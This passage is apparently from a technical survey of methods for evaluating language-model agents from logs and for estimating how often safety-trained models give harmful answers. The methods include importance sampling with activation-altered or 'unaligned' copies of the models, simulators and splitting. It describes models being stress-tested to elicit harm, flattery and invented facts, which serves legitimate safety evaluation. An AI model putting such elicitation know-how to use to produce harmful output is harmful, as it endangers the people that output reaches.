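A simpler approach replays logs without importance weights. For example, some systems save money by switching between a small model and a large one during a run. To evaluate the software that decides when to switch, developers often substitute another model's recorded output and assume that the rest of the run would have stayed the same.

*The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) tested this assumption with about 900 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. The agents used a model with either 4 billion or 14 billion parameters and had up to 50 steps. At two points in each original run, 30% and 70% of the way through, the test software rebuilt the environment by re-executing the earlier commands and gave the agent the recorded history. In one copy the other model took over, and in a control copy the same model continued. When re-executed,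 99.99% of 11,702 commands gave the same return codes as in the original runs.

After an early switch, the first command differed from the log in 74% of runs when the large model took over and in 77% when the small one did. For the controls, the figures were 35% and 6%. The table shows how much of the logged run remained valid, meaning the share of its later steps that came before the first difference.

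| Switch | Point in the run | Still valid after switching | Still valid with the same model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small to large | 30% | 3.2% | 27.3% |
| Large to small | 30% | 8.0% | 73.8% |
| Small to large | 70% | 34.4% | 62.7% |
| Large to small | 70% | 39.4% | 85.8% |

These figures somewhat overstate the practical difference because the comparison required commands to match exactly, so "ls -la" and "ls -al" would count as a divergence. The controls also show how much variation comes from the software that runs the model. Both models always picked the most likely token, which should make them deterministic, yet the small model's control runs differed from the log at least 90% of the time. The two models also used different compressed number formats, so the experiment compares two deployed systems and does not isolate the effect of model size.

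There is much less evidence about outcomes, because the models solved only 0–3% of the tasks in the original runs. Gonuguntla predicted the result of each switch from the new model's own logged attempt at the same task. The predictions were right 97–100% of the time, but only because nearly every run failed. The prediction was wrong in all five cases where either it or the real result was a success. Three runs predicted to fail succeeded, and two predicted to succeed failed. Always predicting failure would have been right in two of the five.

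In five runs, switching models also changed whether the agent solved the task, while none of the 359 control runs had a different outcome from the original. But those five runs involved only three tasks. If switching had no effect, and each task's outcome were equally likely to change in either group, all three would fall in the switched group one time in eight.

Gonuguntla argues that importance sampling would fail on such runs too, because the product of 50 step ratios would collapse and the old model would give almost no probability to most of the new model's commands. *The Replay Gap* does not test this. It treats the early divergence as evidence that the ratios are far from 1, but models that always pick the most likely token can diverge even when the ratios are close to 1. For example, if one model gives two commands probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 and another reverses them, the models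 always choose differently, although the ratios are 0.96 and 1.04.

A more basic problem is that weighting cannot provide information about actions that a deterministic agent never takes, as *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) points out. If both models were truly deterministic, a logged run would have a weight of 1 when the new model would have repeated it exactly and 0 otherwise. After an early switch, none of the 88 runs in one direction and only two of the 90 in the other matched the log to the end, so the average weight would be about 0.01 instead of 1. Anyone who wants to reuse an agent's logs should sample its actions with some randomness and record the probabilities.

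### Weights compared with live runs

Liu and colleagues tested weighted estimators against live runs of agents on four benchmarks: answering questions by searching Wikipedia (HotpotQA), science tasks in a text world (ScienceWorld), household tasks (ALFWorld) and online shopping (WebShop). For each agent under test, they made five versions that replaced 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of its actions with random ones. They ran each version live 64 to 128 times and checked whether estimates from another agent's logs put the five versions in the right order.

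The weights of individual runs spanned 16 to 30 orders of magnitude. One doubly robust estimate reached about 6 × 10²⁰, although the true score could not exceed 1. The table gives rank correlations with the live scores, where 1 means a perfect ordering and −1 a reversed one. The world model is Liu and colleagues' own method. The last column, calculated from the live scores, shows how well it works to assume that more randomness is always worse.

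| Agent under test | Ordinary | Self-normalised | Doubly robust | World model | More random is worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | −0.90 | 0.90 | −0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| ScienceWorld | 0.21 | 0.97 | 0.21 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| ALFWorld, first version | −0.82 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| ALFWorld, third version | −0.70 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| WebShop | −0.90 | 0.90 | −0.20 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

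The self-normalised estimator appears to do well on three of the agents, but Liu and colleagues attribute this to rounding in the computer's arithmetic. On long runs, a single run held nearly all the weight. The world model never beats the simple rule about randomness, so this test gives little evidence of whether it can tell two good agents apart. In a sixth comparison, which mixed two HotpotQA agents, the world model had a correlation of 0.81, but that comparison also included five levels of randomness for each agent.

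The test also approximates the importance weights, because the benchmark software sometimes changes what the agent wrote. In one ALFWorld run, the agent wrote "go to garbagecan 1." when it was already there, and the software executed "go to cabinet 1" instead. The exact probability of that action is a sum over every text that the software would have converted into it. Liu and colleagues substituted the probability of the executed command's own text. The old agents always picked the most likely token, so their logs lacked the coverage that weighting needs. The experiment is good evidence that a practical version of weighting fails on such logs, but it does not show how well exact ratios, computed from the full sums, would do on logs with recorded randomness.

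### Simulating the environment

Liu and colleagues avoid the need for importance weights by training a world model, a learned simulator of the environment, on 256 to 744 logged runs. The model represents each observation as 64 numbers. It generates the next observation by diffusion, starting from random noise and removing the noise in 50 small steps, guided by the history and the latest action. An adapter converts the result into a form the new agent can read, the agent chooses its next action, and the cycle repeats for up to 30 steps. A separate part of the simulator predicts the reward. The estimate is usually the average over 32 simulated runs.

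Simulated runs all count equally, so no single run can dominate the estimate, and adding runs reduces the noise. But adding runs doesn't correct errors in the simulator. If each step independently has a 1% chance of producing a misleading observation, about 39% of 50-step runs will contain at least one.

The estimated scores were far too high. On HotpotQA, the unmodified agent scored 0.165 live and 0.508 in simulation. The third ALFWorld agent succeeded in 25% of live runs, but the estimate was 79%. When all its actions were random, it never succeeded, yet the estimate was still 78%. The rank correlation for this agent ranged from −0.50 to 1.00 across five random seeds. Liu and colleagues present the method as a way to rank agents and acknowledge that rank correlation does not test the accuracy of the scores. A developer who needs to know whether an agent fails 1% or 10% of the time could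 not use these estimates.

Part of the bias may come from the method's theory. The simulator favours observations that lead to futures in which the new agent's actions would be likely. Liu and colleagues derive this from the importance-sampling identity but leave out the division by the old agent's probabilities. They claim that the formula still gives the new agent's exact distribution, but it doesn't. Suppose the old agent chooses between two actions with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the new one with 0.5 and 0.5. Multiplying each action's two probabilities and rescaling the results gives the old agent's 0.9 and 0.1 instead of the new agent's 0.5 and 0.5.

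Restoring the missing division would remove the adjustment, because the remaining ratios average 1 after any observation. This agrees with the cancellation at the start of this section, since the environment responds to an action in the same way whichever agent takes it, and an accurate simulator would not favour either agent. The adjustment did improve the rankings in Liu and colleagues' tests, raising the WebShop correlation from 0.30 to 0.90, possibly by offsetting other errors.

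A low effective sample size gives some warning that importance weights have collapsed. Simulators have no equivalent measure, and Liu and colleagues found no consistent relation between a simulator's errors on held-out data and the accuracy of its estimates. A simulator also has to extrapolate what follows an action that the old agent never took. If the old agent never deleted a customer's files, the logs contain no example of the consequences, and the simulator may predict that deleting them is harmless.

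### Adding a few live trials

Live runs in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the environment, can fill such gaps. In Gonuguntla's experiment, the forked runs needed no importance weights, because the right model had written the first part and the new model produced the rest live. A developer with a limited budget has to choose which situations to test.

Li, Bi and Ding (2026), in *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, choose live trials that complement the logs. Let d(s, a) be how often the new agent takes action a in situation s, and q(s, a) how often the logs and trials together contain that pair. Their method picks trials to minimise

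Σ d(s, a)² / q(s, a)

This sum equals 1 when the data match the new agent's behaviour exactly. Suppose the new agent spends 20% of its steps on a pair that makes up 0.1% of the logs. That pair adds 40 to the sum. If trials make up a tenth of the combined data and half of their steps are on the pair, its contribution falls to about 0.8.

In a grid world, a simulated moon landing and a driving task based on real traffic logs, the method estimated performance more accurately than using logs alone or choosing trials in other ways. Li and colleagues did not test it on language-model agents. Almost every history of such an agent is unique, so a developer would first have to group histories into situations. This again requires that the rest of the run not depend on details that differ within a group.

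## Estimating the probability of rare harmful outputs

In most applications so far, the behaviour policy was whatever model had already written the text. A tester who wants to know how often a model gives a harmful answer can instead choose the behaviour policy. A good choice can make importance sampling far more efficient than sampling directly from the target.

### What plain sampling can reveal

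For a fixed query, let h(y) be 1 if a judge considers response y harmful and 0 otherwise. The harm probability of the query is then

p = E over π of h(y)

where π is the model under test. If p is one in a million and users send the query a million times a day, the model gives an average of one harmful answer a day.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues tested five safety-trained models on 313 harmful queries in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. For each query, they took each model's most predictable answer, then 10,000 randomly sampled answers. A small language model trained for grading judged the answers. The table shows the share of queries that produced at least one harmful answer.

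| Model | Most predictable answer | 10,000 random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

If a model has a probability p of one in a million of giving a harmful answer, 10,000 sampled answers are too few to estimate p accurately. There is a 99% chance that none of them is harmful, which would show with 95% confidence only that p is below about 3 in 10,000. If one is harmful, the estimate is 1 in 10,000, a hundred times too high. The relative standard error of plain sampling with N answers is about 1/√(Np), so reducing it to 10% takes about 100/p answers, or a hundred million here.

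### The ideal proposal

The best possible proposal writes only harmful responses, in the same proportions as the target:

μ*(y) = π(y) h(y) / p

Every response sampled from the ideal proposal μ* has a weight of π(y) / μ*(y) = p, so a single sample gives p exactly. Nobody can use this proposal, because computing its probabilities requires knowing p, but it is a target for practical proposals to approximate.

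When every sampled response is harmful, the self-normalised estimate is 1, so testers need the ordinary estimator. They also can't judge the estimate by checking that the weights average 1, because a good proposal rarely produces the harmless answers that make up most of the target's output. Its average weight can be far below 1 even when the harm estimate is accurate.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the error of a real proposal into two parts. If a fraction r of its responses are harmful, the variance of the estimate, relative to p², is

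(1/N) × [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r]

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the target's and the proposal's harmful responses. The first term is large if the proposal rarely produces harm, and the second if it produces the wrong mixture of harms. With r = 0.2 and χ² = 3, for example, 500 samples give a relative standard error of about 19%, whatever p is. Plain sampling would need about 263,000 samples to match that error at p = 0.0001.

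### Choosing a proposal by cross-entropy

Angell and colleagues use copies of the target model with altered activations as proposals. A stronger alteration raises r but usually raises χ² too, so they search over three settings: the strength of the alteration, the number of opening tokens it applies to, and how much to blend the altered model's token probabilities with the target's.

They look for the proposal μ_φ with the smallest KL divergence from the ideal one. This is a sensible criterion because, by the e^KL rule, that divergence determines roughly how many samples the estimate needs. Apart from a constant, it equals the cross-entropy, −E over μ* of log μ_φ(y). Since they can't sample from μ*, they estimate the cross-entropy by importance sampling as well. They draw k responses from proposals with randomly chosen settings and minimise

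−(1/k) Σ wᵢ h(yᵢ) log μ_φ(yᵢ)

Only harmful responses count, and the same responses can be used to score every setting. The researchers ran this search on 10% of the queries and used the best-scoring proposal for all the queries.

With 1,000 samples per query, most importance-sampling estimates were close to those from 10,000 plain samples. The researchers report an overall saving of 10 to 20 times, and estimates of probabilities around 1 in 10,000 from only 500 samples. They also estimated how often two of the models flatter users or invent facts, using 20 questions for each. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was greatest for the rarer behaviour.

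The plain estimates are themselves very noisy at low probabilities. Ten harmful answers in 10,000 give a 95% interval from about 0.0005 to 0.0018. A single harmful answer gives an interval from about 0.0000025 to 0.00056, a range of more than a factor of 200. Agreement with a plain estimate of 1 in 1,000 is therefore much better evidence than agreement with one of 1 in 10,000.

### Two guards against uneven weights

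The weight of a response is still a product of per-token probability ratios, and a deliberately altered model differs from the target much more than a slightly older version does. Angell and colleagues limit the resulting weight collapse in two ways.

One way to limit weight collapse is to generate only the first tokens of a response with the altered model, then switch back to the target model. Every later token ratio is then exactly 1, so only the opening affects the weight. Suppose the altered model's per-token log-ratios vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the altered model generates all 500 tokens of a response, a weight one standard deviation above the mean on the log scale is about 670,000 times as large as a weight one standard deviation below it. If it generates only the first 20 tokens, the larger weight is about 15 times the smaller. Switching suits queries for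 which the opening words largely decide whether the model refuses. It does little to make harm that begins late in a response more common in the sample.

The other guard mixes the two models at each token. With a share a for the target,

μ_mix(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) = (1 − a) μ_altered(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) + a π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The mixture gives each token at least *a* times its probability under the target, so no token ratio can exceed 1/*a*. The weight of a sequence is the product of its token ratios, so the limit for *T* tokens is (1/*a*)^*T*, or about 10³⁰ when *a* = 0.5 and *T* = 100.

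A tester could instead mix whole responses, choosing at random before each one whether the target or the altered model writes all of it. The probability of a response y under this mixture is (1 − a) μ_altered(y) + a π(y), where a is the probability of choosing the target, so the response's weight cannot exceed 1/a, however long it is. Statisticians call this a defensive mixture.

| Target's share, a | Mixing each of 20 tokens | Mixing each of 100 tokens | Mixing each of 500 tokens | Mixing whole responses |
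|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 million | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 3 × 10¹⁵⁰ | 2 |
| 0.9 | 8.2 | 38,000 | 8 × 10²² | 1.1 |

These are upper limits, and typical weights are much smaller. Angell and colleagues point out that mixing at each token keeps the KL divergence of the proposal from the target finite. This guarantee is weak. With a = 0.5 and 100 tokens, the divergence could still be as large as 69, which would require about 10³⁰ samples by the e^KL rule. Switching after 20 tokens lowers the limit to 2²⁰, or about a million. Mixing whole responses gives a much stronger guarantee, because the variance is then never much worse than that of aN plain samples.

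### Harm that the proposal misses

The most dangerous failure produces no large weights in the sample. Suppose the target gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries. In 20% of these cases it complies from the first word, and in the other 80% it begins with a refusal and then supplies the information anyway. The proposal rarely begins with a refusal, so it complies immediately in 20% of its tries but writes the second kind of answer only once in ten million. Token-level mixing with a = 0.5 over ten opening tokens would permit this 800-fold drop from the target's probability.

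A sample of 1,000 responses from the proposal will contain about 200 that comply at once. If each of these has a weight of 0.0001, the estimate is about 0.00002, with an apparent standard error of 6% of that value. Although these weights are equal, the estimate is five times too low, and about 9,999 repetitions in 10,000 would give nearly the same result. In the other one, a response of the second kind would appear with a weight of 800 and raise the estimate to 0.8. The estimator is unbiased only because of these rare overestimates, and its true standard deviation is 80 times the harm probability.

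With a = 0.5, a defensive mixture would limit the weight of responses of the missing kind to 2. But about 500 of the 1,000 responses would come from the target, so the chance of seeing even one of that kind would be about 4%.

As in the earlier refusal example, this problem can occur even when the effective sample size (ESS) is high, and Yang and colleagues warn that it can also occur when the measured divergence is small. The cross-entropy search has the same weakness. If none of the proposals it tries ever produces the second kind of answer, its samples provide no basis for favoring a proposal that would.

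*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) shows how these estimates can fail when the definition of harm changes. The researchers used a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories and a classifier that scores toxicity. They tuned two methods, one of them Angell and colleagues', to find stories scoring at least 5. On average, the estimates were within 8% of a figure from about a million ordinary samples from the model. When they lowered the threshold to 3 and reused the same stories, the estimates were 58% and 61% too low, because the tuned methods had rarely produced stories that were only moderately toxic.

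### Estimates far below the range of the test

Angell and colleagues report a harm probability of 5.0 × 10⁻¹² for Phi-4 on a question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender. Their comparison with plain sampling does not support a figure this low. The smallest nonzero estimate possible from 10,000 samples is 10⁻⁴, and the researchers raised any estimate below 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁶. They also excluded queries with no harmful answers among the 10,000, which removed a useful check, because an importance-sampling estimate well above 3 in 10,000 would have been clearly wrong for those queries.

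The weights give a lower limit on the harm probability. By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative unbiased estimate exceeds 20 times the true value at most 5% of the time. If the computed probabilities are correct, one can therefore be 95% confident that the harm probability is at least 2.5 × 10⁻¹³. Safety decisions depend on the upper limit, but the weights do not give a comparable one because the proposal may have missed other harmful answers. If all 10,000 plain samples were harmless, they would give an upper limit of about 3 × 10⁻⁴, more than a billion times the lower limit.

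A poor proposal would also produce a very low estimate. If the estimate came from 500 samples, as it seems to have, the weights of all the harmful responses added up to 2.5 × 10⁻⁹. Each of those responses was therefore at least 400 million times as likely under the proposal as under Phi-4. Either Phi-4 almost never gives a harmful answer to this question, or the proposal produced harmful answers that Phi-4 would hardly ever write and missed more likely ones.

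The first explanation is harder to believe because the method estimates how often the judge would call an answer harmful, which includes false alarms. For the figure to be right, the judge would have to wrongly flag fewer than one in 200 billion of Phi-4's answers to this question, which seems unlikely for a judge built on a two-billion-parameter model.

Angell and colleagues also had another model rephrase each query in 25 ways. For the same question, the estimate for Phi-4's worst rewrite was 1.5 × 10⁻³, about 300 million times higher. Plain sampling confirmed that the worst rewrites are generally riskier. With 100 samples per query, Phi-4 gave at least one harmful answer to 31% of the worst rewrites, compared with 5% of the original queries. But this check supports only the high estimates, so nobody can tell how much of the 300-million-fold gap is real.

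The low estimates matter less when the results are used to predict the worst query a deployed model will receive. If F(τ) is the share of queries whose harm probability is at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is 1 − F(τ)ⁿ. For example, if one query in a thousand has a harm probability above 1%, a thousand queries have a 63% chance of including at least one. Angell and colleagues predicted this risk well for held-out rewrites, but they split the rewrites at random, so versions of the same question could appear on both sides of the split. The test therefore provides little evidence about how well the predictions would hold for new kinds of question.

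Yang and colleagues show what better evidence for very low estimates looks like. They chose events whose probabilities they could calculate precisely, such as a particular word v appearing in a 50-token text. The probability of that event is

E over π of Σ π(v | text before position t), counting only positions before v has appeared

Every sampled text contributes to this sum, even if the text never contains v. Plain sampling would need about 10¹¹ texts to estimate the probability of a one-in-a-billion event to within 10%.

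The Iterative Unalignment method trains a copy of the model to produce a rare output more often, while a penalty keeps the copy close to the original. For the small model GPT-2 and words with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, about 1,100 samples were enough for 95% of estimates to be within a factor of ten of the true probability. Plain sampling would have needed about 92 million. Even counting the training of the copy, the method was more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling.

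Importance sampling can therefore work far below 10⁻⁴, but these events are simpler than harmful outputs. Training can push directly towards a known word, while a harmful answer can take many forms. The efficiency gain was much smaller when three words had to appear in any order. For the rarest such event (probability 3.7 × 10⁻⁶), the method was 11 times as efficient as plain sampling once training was included.

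### Random inputs instead of random outputs

In earlier work on a different question, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated how often a random input would make a model pick a certain token. The models always picked the most likely next token, so the only randomness was in the input. The true probabilities, based on about four billion inputs, ranged from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵, and each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times.

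One study used importance sampling to favour inputs likely to trigger a particular token, and compared it with a method that doesn't need to find any input that triggers the token. The second method splits the model's final activations into two parts, recombines parts from different inputs, and counts how many combinations would produce the token. It gets about four billion combinations from 65,000 inputs, but assumes the two parts are independent.

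Importance sampling was more accurate overall, but it often gave an estimate of zero because it had found no triggering input. Wu and Hilton's measure of error is undefined at zero, so they adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a tester facing an unknown risk wouldn't have. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) scored the estimates without this adjustment, using a measure that stays finite at zero. The recombination method then did better than importance sampling. It tends to overestimate the probability of the rarest events, which is usually the safer error.

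### Splitting a rare event into steps

Parulekar and Liu also propose a method that needs no importance weights. It uses a score, s, that shows how close a sample is to the event, and a series of rising thresholds L₁ to L_K, the last of which marks the event itself. The probability of the event is then a product:

p = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ L_K | s ≥ L_K₋₁)

The method can split a one-in-a-million event into six steps, each with a probability of 10%. At each step, it discards the samples below the threshold, copies the rest, and randomly changes the copies while keeping them above the threshold. With 1,000 independent samples per step, the relative standard error would be about 23%. Drawing 6,000 samples directly would almost certainly produce no instance of the event.

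Small random changes to text are difficult to make, so Parulekar and Liu apply them to the model's final activations, using a distribution fitted to activations from ordinary inputs. Their estimates were less biased than those of the recombination method, but the errors varied more from token to token. They acknowledge that some of the activations may not correspond to any real text. They tested only single-token events in models with one to four layers. The reference probabilities are also noisy, since four billion inputs contain only about four instances of a one-in-a-billion event.

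*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) applies the same kind of product, with steps of increasing severity, to models whose internals the tester cannot see.

### Resampling partway through a response

Sequential Monte Carlo, the family of methods that includes particle filters, can also work on unfinished text. It generates many responses in parallel and, at intervals, copies the promising ones and drops others. But a judge can usually recognise harm only in a finished response. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) addresses this with a learned function that predicts, from an unfinished response, how likely the complete one is to have the target property.

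Liu and colleagues' Weighted Ensemble method needs no such training. The target model generates every token, so there are no token ratios to multiply. Each time generation pauses, the method groups the unfinished responses by similarity, using the model's internal activations at first and the harm score later. It then gives each group about the same number of continuations and divides the group's total weight equally among its continuations.

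Suppose 10 of 1,000 unfinished responses fall into a risky group and 990 into an ordinary one. After resampling, each group has 500. Each risky response then has a weight of 0.01/500 = 0.00002, and each ordinary one has a weight of 0.99/500 = 0.00198. If 25 of the risky responses are harmful, they add 0.0005 to the estimate. Without resampling, the 10 risky responses would have produced 0.5 harmful ones on average.

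Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased however the responses are grouped, but poor grouping makes it noisier. When they grouped responses at random, the method found no toxic stories in 91% of runs, even though this version had the highest reported effective sample size (ESS). The 500 risky responses in the example share only 10 openings, so they provide less information than 500 independent responses would.

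The method works better with new definitions of harm because all the text comes from the target. When Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold from 5 to 3, the versions that used internal activations were still within about 2% of the reference. The method can still miss a kind of harm that has no early signs, but the weight of that harm can't become as extreme as it can with a bad proposal.

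Comparisons between these methods are less conclusive. For one story opening with a toxicity probability of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, the best version of Weighted Ensemble was 2.2 times as efficient as plain sampling. By the same calculation, Angell and colleagues' method and twisted sequential Monte Carlo were only 0.6 and 0.5 times as efficient. Both estimated zero in only about 10% of runs, whereas plain sampling would have done so in about 84%, but they sometimes overestimated badly. The reference probability comes from only about 13 toxic stories, so it could easily be off by a quarter, which is much more than the differences of a few per cent that Liu and colleagues report between methods.

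They also compared the methods on harmful queries to Llama-3.1-8B. For a query about disinformation, 2.3% of the responses from their version of Angell and colleagues' proposal were harmful, compared with 2.6% of the target's own responses. A proposal helps only if it produces harmful responses more often than the target does, so this comparison is weak evidence about how the original method performs when properly tuned.

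### Reasoning models and conversations

Angell and colleagues tested the method only on single answers from models that don't reason at length before answering, though they describe how to extend it to reasoning models and conversations.

As with agents, the weight has to cover the model's reasoning, which may run to thousands of tokens, even if the judge scores only the answer. Switching back to the target model after the opening would keep the weights manageable, but then only the first few lines of reasoning would come from the altered model. If the decision to help with a harmful request usually comes later, sampling this way would barely increase the rate of harmful outputs.

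In a conversation, the weights multiply across turns. With token-level mixing at a = 0.5, altering the first 20 tokens of each of ten replies (200 tokens in all) raises the limit on the weight to 2²⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰. The tester also needs a simulated user to respond to each reply. The simulated user's probabilities cancel from the weight, as those of an agent's environment do. The result therefore estimates the probability of harm with the simulated user, and importance weights cannot correct for differences in how real users behave.
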